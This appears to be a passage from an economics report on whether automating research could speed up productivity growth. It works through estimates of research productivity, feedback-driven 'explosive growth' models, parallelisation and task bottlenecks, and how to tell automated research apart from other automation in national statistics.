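In the 2017 draft of the paper, Bloom and colleagues measure TFP growth in the United States by decade from the 1930s. They measure research effort as investment in intellectual property, taken from the national accounts, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films.

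Research effort on this measure rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth slowed by less than a factor of two. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, and most of that fall reflects the rise in effort. At this rate research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

If λ is 1, research productivity falls by about β percent each time TFP rises by 1 percent. The draft's estimate of β for the whole economy was 3.4. The published estimate, which Erdil and colleagues compare with their own, is about 3.1, so r is about 0.32.

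National figures could be misleading if a growing economy keeps adding new products, because total research would rise even if the research on each product, and the results of that research, stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual technologies and firms.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity (percent a year) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
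| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9 or −6.2 | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4 or +1.3 | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |

These figures come from the draft, and the crops have two values because Bloom and colleagues measured crop research in two ways. Research productivity fell in nearly every case. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but only just over one year in 2006. That number had risen in the decade before 1985, so progress in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

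Chips have the lowest positive β in the table even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. The number of transistors per chip grew by about 35 percent a year, so each 1 percent of improvement made further improvement only 0.2 percent harder. Research productivity fell quickly because chips improved so much, and companies maintained that growth by raising research effort 18-fold.

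A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, disputes this interpretation. It follows the patents of American firms over 45 years and finds that average patents per unit of research input rose. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because changes in patent law can alter how many patents firms file even if their inventions don't change. But if the study is right, the problem may lie in turning ideas into growth, which more research alone would not fix.

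### The units of β

The value of β depends on how A enters the production function. In the growth accounting identity, A multiplies the output of capital and labour together. Many growth models instead use labour-augmenting technology, which acts as if it multiplied the number of workers:

Output = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

With a capital share of 0.36, a 1 percent rise in labour-augmenting technology raises output by only 0.64 percent when capital is fixed. TFP growth of 1 percent is therefore equivalent to labour-augmenting growth of about 1.56 percent. The same historical record gives a lower β (3.1 × 0.64 = 2.0) and a higher r (0.50 instead of 0.32) when productivity is measured in labour-augmenting units.

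The data used to estimate β appear to be in TFP units, although the theory section of the 2017 draft uses the labour-augmenting form. In the paper's 2019 online appendix, Bloom and colleagues describe taking the official TFP series from 1950 onwards and adding back the contribution of research and other intellectual property. They don't mention converting the series to labour-augmenting units.

The growth rate of the series supports this. It averaged 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while Jones's accounting for almost the same years, which does multiply TFP growth by 1 ÷ (1 − α), gives 2.0 percent.

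Treating 3.1 as a labour-augmenting β would therefore understate the long-run effect of research on output per hour by about a third. Converting r to 0.50 and then applying the capital multiplier would count the induced capital twice.

### A tenfold rise in research effort

Suppose TFP is growing by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1. Research effort must already be growing by 3.1 percent a year to sustain this. Now suppose automation raises effort to ten times its previous trend and keeps it there.

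TFP growth jumps from 1 to 10 percent a year, because growth is proportional to effort. But faster growth uses up the easier ideas sooner. If x is TFP relative to its old trend, growth at any moment is:

TFP growth = 1 percent × 10 ÷ x^3.1

Growth falls as x rises, and returns to 1 percent when x^3.1 reaches 10. At that point x is 10^(1 ÷ 3.1), or about 2.1. Solving the equation for the years in between gives:

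x^3.1 = 10 − 9 × e^(−0.031 × years)

| Years after the rise | TFP growth (percent a year) | TFP relative to old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.70 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.96 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 2.10 |

Over the first ten years, TFP grows by about 5 percent a year on average, faster than in any decade on record in the United States. This is a level effect, meaning that TFP ends up above its old trend but its long-run growth rate does not rise. If capital keeps pace with output, output per hour eventually reaches about 3.2 times its old trend, because the capital multiplier applies to the whole TFP gain.

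A lower λ would slow the gain in TFP without changing its final size, provided r stayed at 0.32. With λ at 0.75, TFP growth would start at 5.6 percent instead of 10 percent, and after ten years TFP would be 34 percent above trend instead of 48 percent. It would still eventually reach 2.1 times its trend level.

Smaller rises in effort have much smaller effects. The survey of OpenAI staff implied that AI agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If the same were true of all research, TFP growth would initially rise from 1 to 1.7 percent a year, and TFP would end up about 19 percent above its old trend.

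### What the past contribution implies

Epoch AI's estimate that research adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth does not put a ceiling on what research could add in future. In steady growth, its contribution is the product of two numbers:

Contribution of research = r × growth of research effort

By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research effort rose about 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, or roughly 2.5 percent a year. Dividing a contribution of 0.4 percentage points by that growth rate gives an r of about 0.16. This is half the usual estimate, mainly because Epoch AI attributes less than half of TFP growth to research, while Bloom and colleagues attribute all of it.

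Even with this lower r, research could add much more to productivity growth if effort grew faster. If automation raised the growth of research effort to 25 percent a year, the contribution would eventually reach 4 percentage points a year. It would stay there only while effort kept growing that fast, or about ninefold every decade. If effort instead rose tenfold and then returned to its old growth rate, TFP would end up about 45 percent above trend.

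Research contributed little to past growth partly because researchers are slow to train and expensive to employ, so research effort grew slowly. Automation would let it grow faster. But machines could also add labour to ordinary work much faster than population growth ever has, so this doesn't show that automating research matters more than automating ordinary work, only that their shares of past growth are a poor way to compare them.

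### Why r is uncertain

Erdil and colleagues re-examined the American data behind the estimate of 3.1. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and TFP by 1.41 percent, so dividing TFP growth by research growth gives an r of 0.27. They then fitted a version of the idea production function that includes random shocks, because TFP sometimes falls, which the basic equation doesn't allow. They looked for the values of λ and β that made the historical data most likely, and repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

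| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| r | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, assuming λ is above zero | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard error on r is huge mostly because λ was negative in 6 of the 100 resampled versions. A negative λ would mean that more research slows progress. Leaving those 6 versions out gives a much narrower range.

λ and β are hard to estimate separately because TFP and research effort both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. Economists would learn most from periods when effort jumped and TFP did not, or the reverse. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data provide only about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations.

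The data also can't rule out that research effort, as measured here, has no effect on TFP. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks growth in the number of researchers has driven American TFP must believe it for other reasons.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's work on research budgets is better evidence of cause and effect than two rising trends, but it covers only public research and doesn't give a value of r for the whole economy.

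Much of the difficulty in measuring research productivity is deciding which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not build a series that covered all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. For chips, their estimates of the fall in research productivity range from a factor of 8 to a factor of about 350, depending on which companies' research they include. The largest estimates come from counting only Intel, or only Intel and its rival AMD, and Intel was a tiny company in 1971.

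The estimate of β also depends on the wage used to convert research spending into research effort. The average college graduate may have become less exceptional as more people went to college, in which case pay for an equally talented researcher has risen faster than average graduate pay. Adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this lowers β for the whole economy to 2.5. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead of a graduate wage gives 2.6. Either value raises r to about 0.4.

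New researchers may also be less productive than existing ones. Bloom and colleagues argue that their method allows for this, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to spending. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that dividing spending by wages may not fully correct for it. If so, true research effort has grown more slowly than measured, and r is higher. For example, if true growth were 4 percent a year instead of 5.15, simple division would give an r of 0.35 instead of 0.27.

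An r estimated from human research could be too low for automated research, because a laboratory that hires more people may have to accept less talented ones, whereas each added copy of a model has the same ability. But copies of the same model are also more likely than people to have the same ideas.

A lasting tenfold rise in effort eventually multiplies TFP by 1.8 if r is 0.25 and by 2.5 if r is 0.4. These results differ much less than the estimates of λ and β do. The larger risk is that the equation may not hold when effort rises far beyond the range in the data.

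### When research speeds up research

The tenfold example assumes that effort rises once, for reasons outside the model. If machines do the research, better technology can also increase research effort. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

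They identify two loops. In the technological loop, better AI software or chips provide more machine researchers, who improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

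A simplified version of this condition is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the amount of machine research depends on how efficient AI software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much is spent on computing, which rises in line with output. The number of human researchers stays fixed. Machines do the same share of research tasks in every field, and this share sets how much extra machine research adds to total research effort. For example, if machines do 30 percent of the tasks, a 1 percent rise in machine research raises total effort by 0.3 percent.

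If machine research rises by 1 percent, software, chips and TFP each improve according to their own r. The capital multiplier, 1 ÷ (1 − α), scales up the effect of the TFP gain on output. Adding up the effects gives the further rise in machine research:

Loop strength = automated share × (r for software + r for chips + r for TFP ÷ (1 − α))

If the loop strength is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last, so growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the acceleration fades.

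Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips gives an r of 5. Their β of 3.1 for TFP gives 0.32, or 0.50 after the capital multiplier. The return to software research is much less certain, and this calculation assumes it is 2. The three terms add up to 7.5 (5 + 0.50 + 2), so growth would explode once machines did more than about 13 percent of research tasks in every field (1 ÷ 7.5 = 0.13).

The 13 percent threshold is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends mostly on the r of 5 for chips. That value attributes all progress in chips to research by chip companies, although some of it came from other fields such as materials science. It is also based on transistors per chip, which is not the same as computing per dollar. When Bloom and colleagues instead used TFP in the semiconductor industry, with the faster-rising wage series, β was 0.3, which lowers the r for chips to 3.3 and raises the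 threshold to 17 percent.

The uncertain β for TFP hardly changes the threshold, but it matters if the economic loop has to work alone:

| β for TFP, with λ = 1 | Automated share needed for an explosion, all three fields (percent) | Loop strength if machines do all research but software and chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 1.56 |
| 2.5 | 13.1 | 0.63 |
| 3.1 | 13.3 | 0.50 |
| 4.1 | 13.5 | 0.38 |

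The last row corresponds to Erdil and colleagues' r of about 0.245. Fully automating research on general technology would not cause an explosion by itself at any of the estimated values of β. An explosion would require β below about 1.6. At a loop strength of 0.50, feedback would double the eventual gain from any improvement, and growth would then settle down. Mistaking 3.1 for a labour-augmenting figure would lower the calculated loop strength from 0.50 to 0.32.

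Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which machines do all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. When calibrated to trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. The simplified formula helps explain why the 5 percent could matter. If only software research were automated, an explosion would require an r for software above 1. Automating 5 percent of other research adds 0.05 × 5.5, or about 0.28, to the loop strength, so an r for software just above 0.72 would be enough.

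Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee rapid growth soon. If the loop strength were only slightly above 1, growth could take decades to accelerate noticeably. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so if the model produces a singularity, something it leaves out would eventually limit growth.

### How much research can run at once

Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models have no limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at the same time. In these models, a λ below 1 makes extra researchers less useful, but enough of them can still produce any rate of progress. With λ at 0.5, for instance, a hundredfold rise in effort makes TFP grow ten times as fast.

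Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join the team. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, and they often need the results of one round before they can plan the next. Doubling the inputs to ordinary production can at least double output, because a second factory can repeat what the first one does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

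He therefore adds a second input, parallelisation technology, which is anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The scarcer of the two inputs, the raw amount of research or the ability to run it in parallel, then limits useful research effort.

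In the tenfold example, suppose that laboratories could use only four times the normal amount of effort at once. TFP growth would start at 4 percent a year instead of 10. If the limit never rose relative to trend, TFP would end up at 1.6 times its old trend instead of 2.1 times. If better tools gradually raised the limit to ten times the normal amount, TFP would still reach 2.1 times its old trend, but later.

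In an economy with feedback, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

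Trammell thinks the limit has rarely mattered in the past, because researchers themselves were scarcer. Historical estimates of r therefore contain little information about it. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He also notes that machines should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. But AI experiments have steps that must happen in order, and adding chips allows more experiments without making any of them finish sooner.

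Nobody has measured the limits of parallel research work well. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Keeping the time short and the problem fixed would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

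### Bottlenecks among research tasks

Tasks that machines can't do can also hold back automated research. The simplified explosion condition assumes that enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) drops that assumption. He is the Jones of Jones and Summers, not the Charles Jones who introduced the idea production function.

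In his model a research project consists of many tasks, and people can do all of them but machines only some. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses machines wherever they cost less than people for the same work, and divides its money between the two to make the fastest progress. The tasks are complements, as thinking and experiments are in AI research.

The gain from better machines depends on how much of the budget goes to them. For a small improvement, the model gives:

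Percentage rise in the rate of progress = machines' share of research spending × percentage rise in machine productivity

If machines became 10 percent more productive at the tasks they already do, research at American universities would speed up by about 0.4 percent, because 4 percent of spending goes on equipment and software. In physics, where the share is 15 percent, research would speed up by 1.5 percent.

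For larger improvements, the result depends on the share of tasks that machines do and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table applies Jones's formula to a laboratory that previously used only people. It shows how many times faster the laboratory would progress on the same budget if machines did the automated tasks at a tenth of the cost of people or for free.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Half of tasks, ten times cheaper | Half of tasks, free | 90 percent of tasks, ten times cheaper | 90 percent of tasks, free |
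|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 10 | 7.3 | about 2,200 |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks makes only a modest difference when machines are ten times cheaper than people, but it matters much more when their work is free. With fixed proportions, machines that do half of the tasks can at most double the rate of progress, however capable or cheap they become, because the laboratory still has to pay people for the other half. With an elasticity of 0.7, the value that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, the same machines could speed up research tenfold if their work were free.

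A tenfold rise in effective research effort, as in the earlier example, would therefore require machines to do at least 90 percent of tasks if proportions are fixed, 68 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and half if it is 0.7. A larger research budget would lower these figures. The table shows only the immediate change in the rate of progress, and the speed-up would fade as ideas became harder to find.

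Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the share of automated tasks rises fast enough. This is consistent with Jones's formula, in which the limit disappears as the last human tasks are automated. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Jones stresses that even extremely capable machines may speed up a field only modestly while people still do important tasks, and that the number of these tasks will vary between fields, from software design to cancer drugs.

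## Can the measures tell automated research from other automation?

Automated research raises TFP by producing new ideas, but machines can also raise it by doing ordinary work more cheaply. In the earlier call centre example, TFP rose by about 2.6 percent because machines did the work at a slightly lower cost than people had. If firms across the country did the same, national TFP would rise even without new discoveries.

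### The task formula

Economists estimate such gains with the approximation used earlier to compare cheaper research with cheaper labour. It follows from a theorem Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain = share of GDP affected × cost saving

If machines take over tasks that account for 5 percent of GDP and do them at 20 percent lower cost, TFP rises by about 1 percent.

Two forecasts from 2024 use this formula and differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. Their inputs come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows Acemoglu's ten-year forecast with only that input changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

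| Input | Acemoglu (percent) | Aghion and Bunel (percent) | Acemoglu's forecast with this input changed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could do | 20 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Fraction of those tasks worth automating | 23 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5 | 57 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of GDP affected, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. The other two give the cost saving, which is 14 percent for Acemoglu and 23 percent for Aghion and Bunel. They therefore disagree mostly about how much work AI will do, and less about how much money it will save on each task.

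*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for three scenarios that run to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the tasks that people did before, and TFP ends up 0.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of those tasks, at less than half the cost, and TFP ends up 13.4 percent higher.

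The formula gives the same TFP gain whether AI replaces a worker or helps the worker finish sooner, because only the fall in cost matters. It also treats research like any other task, so if AI made research cheaper, a forecast based on the formula would include the money saved but not the value of any extra discoveries.

### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much American growth since 1950 depended on automation of every kind. In their model, output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines. TFP growth has two parts:

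TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The first part, baseline growth, comes from people getting better at their tasks and from anything that helps people and machines equally. The second part is the extra gain from using machines, which improve faster than people.

In this model, handing a task to a machine adds nothing to TFP at first, because a firm switches as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Automation therefore contributes nothing to growth if the term covers only the switch and not the later improvement.

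To apply the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly automation had spread, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines did in each sector over time. They call this measurement "heroic". In the January 2026 draft, they report that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year after that.

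They also assume that the next tasks to be automated require at least as much labour as the average task people still do. This is plausible because work that people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

With these inputs, baseline growth was at most −0.1 percent a year, while TFP grew by 1.2 percent. The faster improvement of machines therefore accounts for at least 1.3 percentage points a year, slightly more than all of TFP growth. Since the capital share averaged 0.35, machines must have improved at least 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people (1.3 ÷ 0.35).

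Jones and Tonetti find that 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did.

The loss is so large because the tasks are "weak links", meaning that each one is essential and more of one does little to make up for less of another. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and the economy spends a shrinking share of its income on them, so further improvement matters less and less. Something like this has happened with computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

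The size of the loss depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The March version, which gives 87 percent, uses 0.3. The January draft used 0.5 and got 134 percent, hence its statement that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. The loss can exceed 100 percent because baseline growth was negative. Other elasticities in the January draft gave results from 45 to 284 percent, and halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate also gave 45 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Concluding that automation mattered a great deal is safer than relying on any one of these figures.

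The shares of TFP growth due to research and to automation can add up to more than 100 percent, because stopping either one could have eliminated most of the growth. Without research, machines would have improved much more slowly, and firms would have had less reason to hand them new tasks. So if automation accounts for 87 percent of TFP growth, research can still account for more than 13 percent.

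Weak links also limit what ordinary automation can do in future. Suppose machines could do a fixed set of tasks in unlimited amounts, and that these tasks now account for a share s of GDP. With an elasticity σ between tasks, output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 percent. If the automated tasks made up a third of GDP, roughly what Jones and Tonetti assume for work that needs only a computer, output would rise by 50 percent. That increase would fall to 19 percent with the elasticity of 0.3 that they now prefer.

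### Two economies

In two hypothetical countries, TFP grows by 1 percent a year, the capital share is 36 percent, and research spending is 3.4 percent of GDP, all of it spent on people. In both countries, machines then start to do some of the work for half what it costs at today's wages.

One country immediately automates all of its research and nothing else. Its laboratories keep their budgets on the same path as before, so research effort doubles. With the idea production function used earlier (β of 3.1 and λ of 1), TFP growth jumps to 2 percent a year and then gradually falls back.

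The other country automates only production. Machines take over 28 percent of people's work at a steady pace over 20 years, which makes TFP the same in both countries by the end. The results for this country come from the task equations in Korinek and colleagues, with an elasticity of 0.5.

In this simplified comparison, displaced workers find other jobs, discoveries come into use immediately, and people in both countries invest enough to keep the return on capital constant.

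| | Research only, year 5 | Production only, year 5 | Research only, year 20 | Production only, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP (percent above old trend) | 4 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Labour productivity (percent above old trend) | 7 | 10 | 21 | 55 |
| Capital share (percent) | 39 | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Research spending (percent of GDP) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

After five years, it would be very hard to tell the countries apart. The capital share has risen by 3 points in both. In the research country it rose all at once, when the money that had paid researchers went to the owners of machines instead, whereas in the production country it will keep rising for a long time.

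The research spending share doesn't distinguish the two countries even after 20 years. It falls in both, in the research country because GDP rises above its old trend while laboratory budgets don't, and in the production country because researchers' wages rise more slowly than GDP. The share would be more useful if laboratories responded to cheaper research by expanding. If they had doubled their budgets, the share would have jumped to 6.8 percent at the start.

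Labour productivity and the capital share do distinguish the countries after 20 years. In the research country, labour productivity has risen by about as much as the capital multiplier predicts from the rise in TFP, and the capital share has been flat since the initial jump. In the production country, labour productivity has risen by much more than the multiplier predicts, and the capital share is 13 points higher than at the start.

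This test fails if machines become extremely cheap. Suppose machines in the production country did the same 28 percent of work for 1 percent of its original cost. The country would then spend so little on that work that its capital share would rise only to 38 percent. TFP would be 46 percent above trend and labour productivity 87 percent above it, which is close to the proportion that research would produce.

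The capital share can also rise because of higher monopoly profits, without any automation.

### Measuring innovation as a separate sector

Measuring the productivity of research would make the two countries easier to tell apart. From the first year, laboratories in the research country do twice as much research for the same money, while those in the production country do not.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, take a similar approach. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces commercial knowledge such as software, R&D and designs, and a downstream sector, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. Better technology in the upstream sector then raises labour productivity in two ways:

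Production effect = upstream sector's share of the economy × upstream TFP growth

Use effect = share of income paid to knowledge capital × growth of that capital per hour worked

If the upstream sector makes up 10 percent of the economy and AI raises its TFP growth by 3 percentage points, the production effect adds 0.3 points to national labour productivity growth. If firms downstream then use 3 percent more knowledge capital per hour each year, and that capital earns 10 percent of income, the use effect adds another 0.3 points.

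Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the two effects of software, including research on software, accounted for half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. Labour productivity in nonfarm business grew by 2.0 percent a year over that period, up from 0.8 percent between 2012 and 2017. Software also accounted for half of this acceleration, and for more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity.

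They argue that AI is already visible in these figures, partly because an important advance in language models came in 2017. But the estimates cover all software, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. Much of the gain probably came from ordinary programs and online services.

They estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They expect AI to have a larger and earlier effect than steam because the sector it improves is already large. Steam engines took about a century after their introduction to reach 4 percent of British GDP, while software already accounts for about 4 percent of GDP in some countries, and knowledge production as a whole for 10 to 15 percent.

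The upstream sector is broader than research because it also includes marketing and the redesign of business processes. A rise in its productivity could therefore come from cheaper advertising. More fundamentally, the accounts value firms' own research at cost, so a laboratory that doubled its output on the same budget would show no gain in productivity. The method needs a price index for research results, which is as hard to build as the index for machine research discussed earlier.

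The growth accounts also treat AI differently from the task formula, because they count software as capital. A widely used measure of which tasks AI could do includes those that would take half as long if somebody wrote extra software for them. The task formula counts the resulting gain as TFP, but part of it could appear in the growth accounts as capital deepening.

### Research within the AI scenarios

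Korinek and colleagues separate research from other automation inside a single model. They split the TFP gain as follows:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × (rise in the stock of ideas + share of tasks done with AI × gain per task)

Part of the TFP gain comes from research, which raises the stock of ideas, and the rest comes from AI's direct effect on ordinary work. The research part equals the rise in the stock of ideas multiplied by the labour share of 0.6.

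| Result in 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in TFP (percent) | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Rise in the stock of ideas (percent) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| TFP gain from the extra ideas (points) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Capital share (percent; 40 without AI) | 40.6 | 43.9 | 54.8 |

Research accounts for only about 3 percent of the TFP gain in the extreme scenario and 6 percent in the modest one. The capital share rises most in the extreme scenario, as it does in the country that automates only production.

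The research channel is small mainly because research in the model receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so research effort rises only as much as GDP does. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32 percent higher, but most of that rise comes after 2027, which leaves little time for new ideas to accumulate. If effort stayed at its 2030 level relative to trend, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent higher instead of 0.6 percent.

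A larger rise in effort would change the result. If machines doubled research effort immediately, as in the country that automates only research, TFP would be 3.6 percent above trend after four years. That is about ten times the contribution of research in the extreme scenario.

The model also leaves out any effect of new ideas on AI itself. If AI research produces better AI, the benefit appears in the assumed gain per task, so the model counts it as ordinary automation. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research channel is probably a lower bound. It includes the benefit to research from a richer economy, but not the effect of AI companies directing most of their machines towards research.

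### Which kind of automation matters more?

Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett argue that broad automation will matter more than automated research at every stage, partly because research accounts for only 20 percent of past labour productivity growth and a small share of spending. Neither figure is a good guide to what much cheaper research could do. Their other arguments concern what broad automation could achieve, whether AI can speed up its own development, and which jobs will be automated first.

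Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could make growth at least ten times faster, with formal research playing only a minor part. They expect automation to make the economy much larger. A larger economy could invest more, and its workers and machines would learn more from practice.

Weak links are a serious objection to this argument. Charles Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them, so the large gains will come later. But research has weak links too, so this objection gives no clear reason to expect more from automated research than from other automation.

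AI research might be an exception, because better AI could do more research on AI. Erdil and Barnett accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, this feedback loop would have about an even chance of continuing to accelerate. They doubt it will, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the two inputs were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in manufacturing, the loop would stall before AI software became ten times more efficient. They also note that scientists have been automating their programming for decades, first with ready-made code libraries and then with AI tools, and research has not accelerated dramatically.

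Critics reply that AI coding tools became very good only recently, so the lack of an earlier acceleration is weak evidence. They also point to a second loop, in which AI improves chip design and the same spending then buys more experiments. This loop matters a great deal for whether growth becomes explosive. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could speed up chip supply, but only if companies use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably beyond it. The two sides are closer on this point than they seem, because an acceleration that depends on building more chip factories needs both automated research and other automation.

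Other critics object that GDP is the wrong standard. A cure for cancer could be worth far more to people than it adds to output. A government might value research on weapons, computer security or chips for the power it brings, even if automating shops and offices would add more to GDP. These objections don't refute Erdil and Barnett's claim, which concerns economic value, but they do mean that a country could reasonably give priority to automated research while expecting most of its growth to come from elsewhere.

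### Will machines take over research jobs first?

Erdil and Barnett also argue that most research jobs will be among the harder ones to automate. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from a US government database of occupations, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also asked the language model GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks in 12 common research occupations, and found that much of the work needs physical presence or long, complicated work on a computer.

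They conclude that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. On this view, several disruptive waves of job losses will come before any great acceleration in science.

Critics give several reasons why AI research in particular could be automated early. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the machines are expensive to run. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. AI companies understand their own work, keep detailed records of it and face few rules about who may do it. These are good reasons to expect early automation at AI companies, but they apply much less to a laboratory that tests drugs on living tissue.

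By late 2026, the waves of job losses had not happened. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects so far on the American labour market as relatively muted. Unemployment was still 4.1 percent in September, according to a Chinese news report on a discussion with Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). McCrory said that AI use looked more like help for skilled workers than wholesale replacement.

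AI also did little of the economy's work. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with tasks making up 14 percent of work, and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. With a labour share of 0.6 and the gains per task that they assume for 2026, this use would have raised TFP by 0.3 to 0.4 percent in total, which would be easy to miss among TFP's usual fluctuations.

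AI research was much further ahead, at least at OpenAI, where by October 2026 agents completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. This is evidence against the prediction that machines would transform ordinary jobs before they transformed research.

But it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's narrower claim about machines taking over a researcher's whole job. OpenAI's staff still did most of the high-level planning and often had to step in on longer tasks. OpenAI is also a single company whose research happens almost entirely on computers, so its experience is weak evidence of how soon machines could run a medical laboratory.

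The pace of automation matters as much as its order. If AI continues the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti's model predicts that growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, with growth of 13 percent by 2040, is too slow, and predicts at least 30 percent by then because he expects automation to happen sooner.

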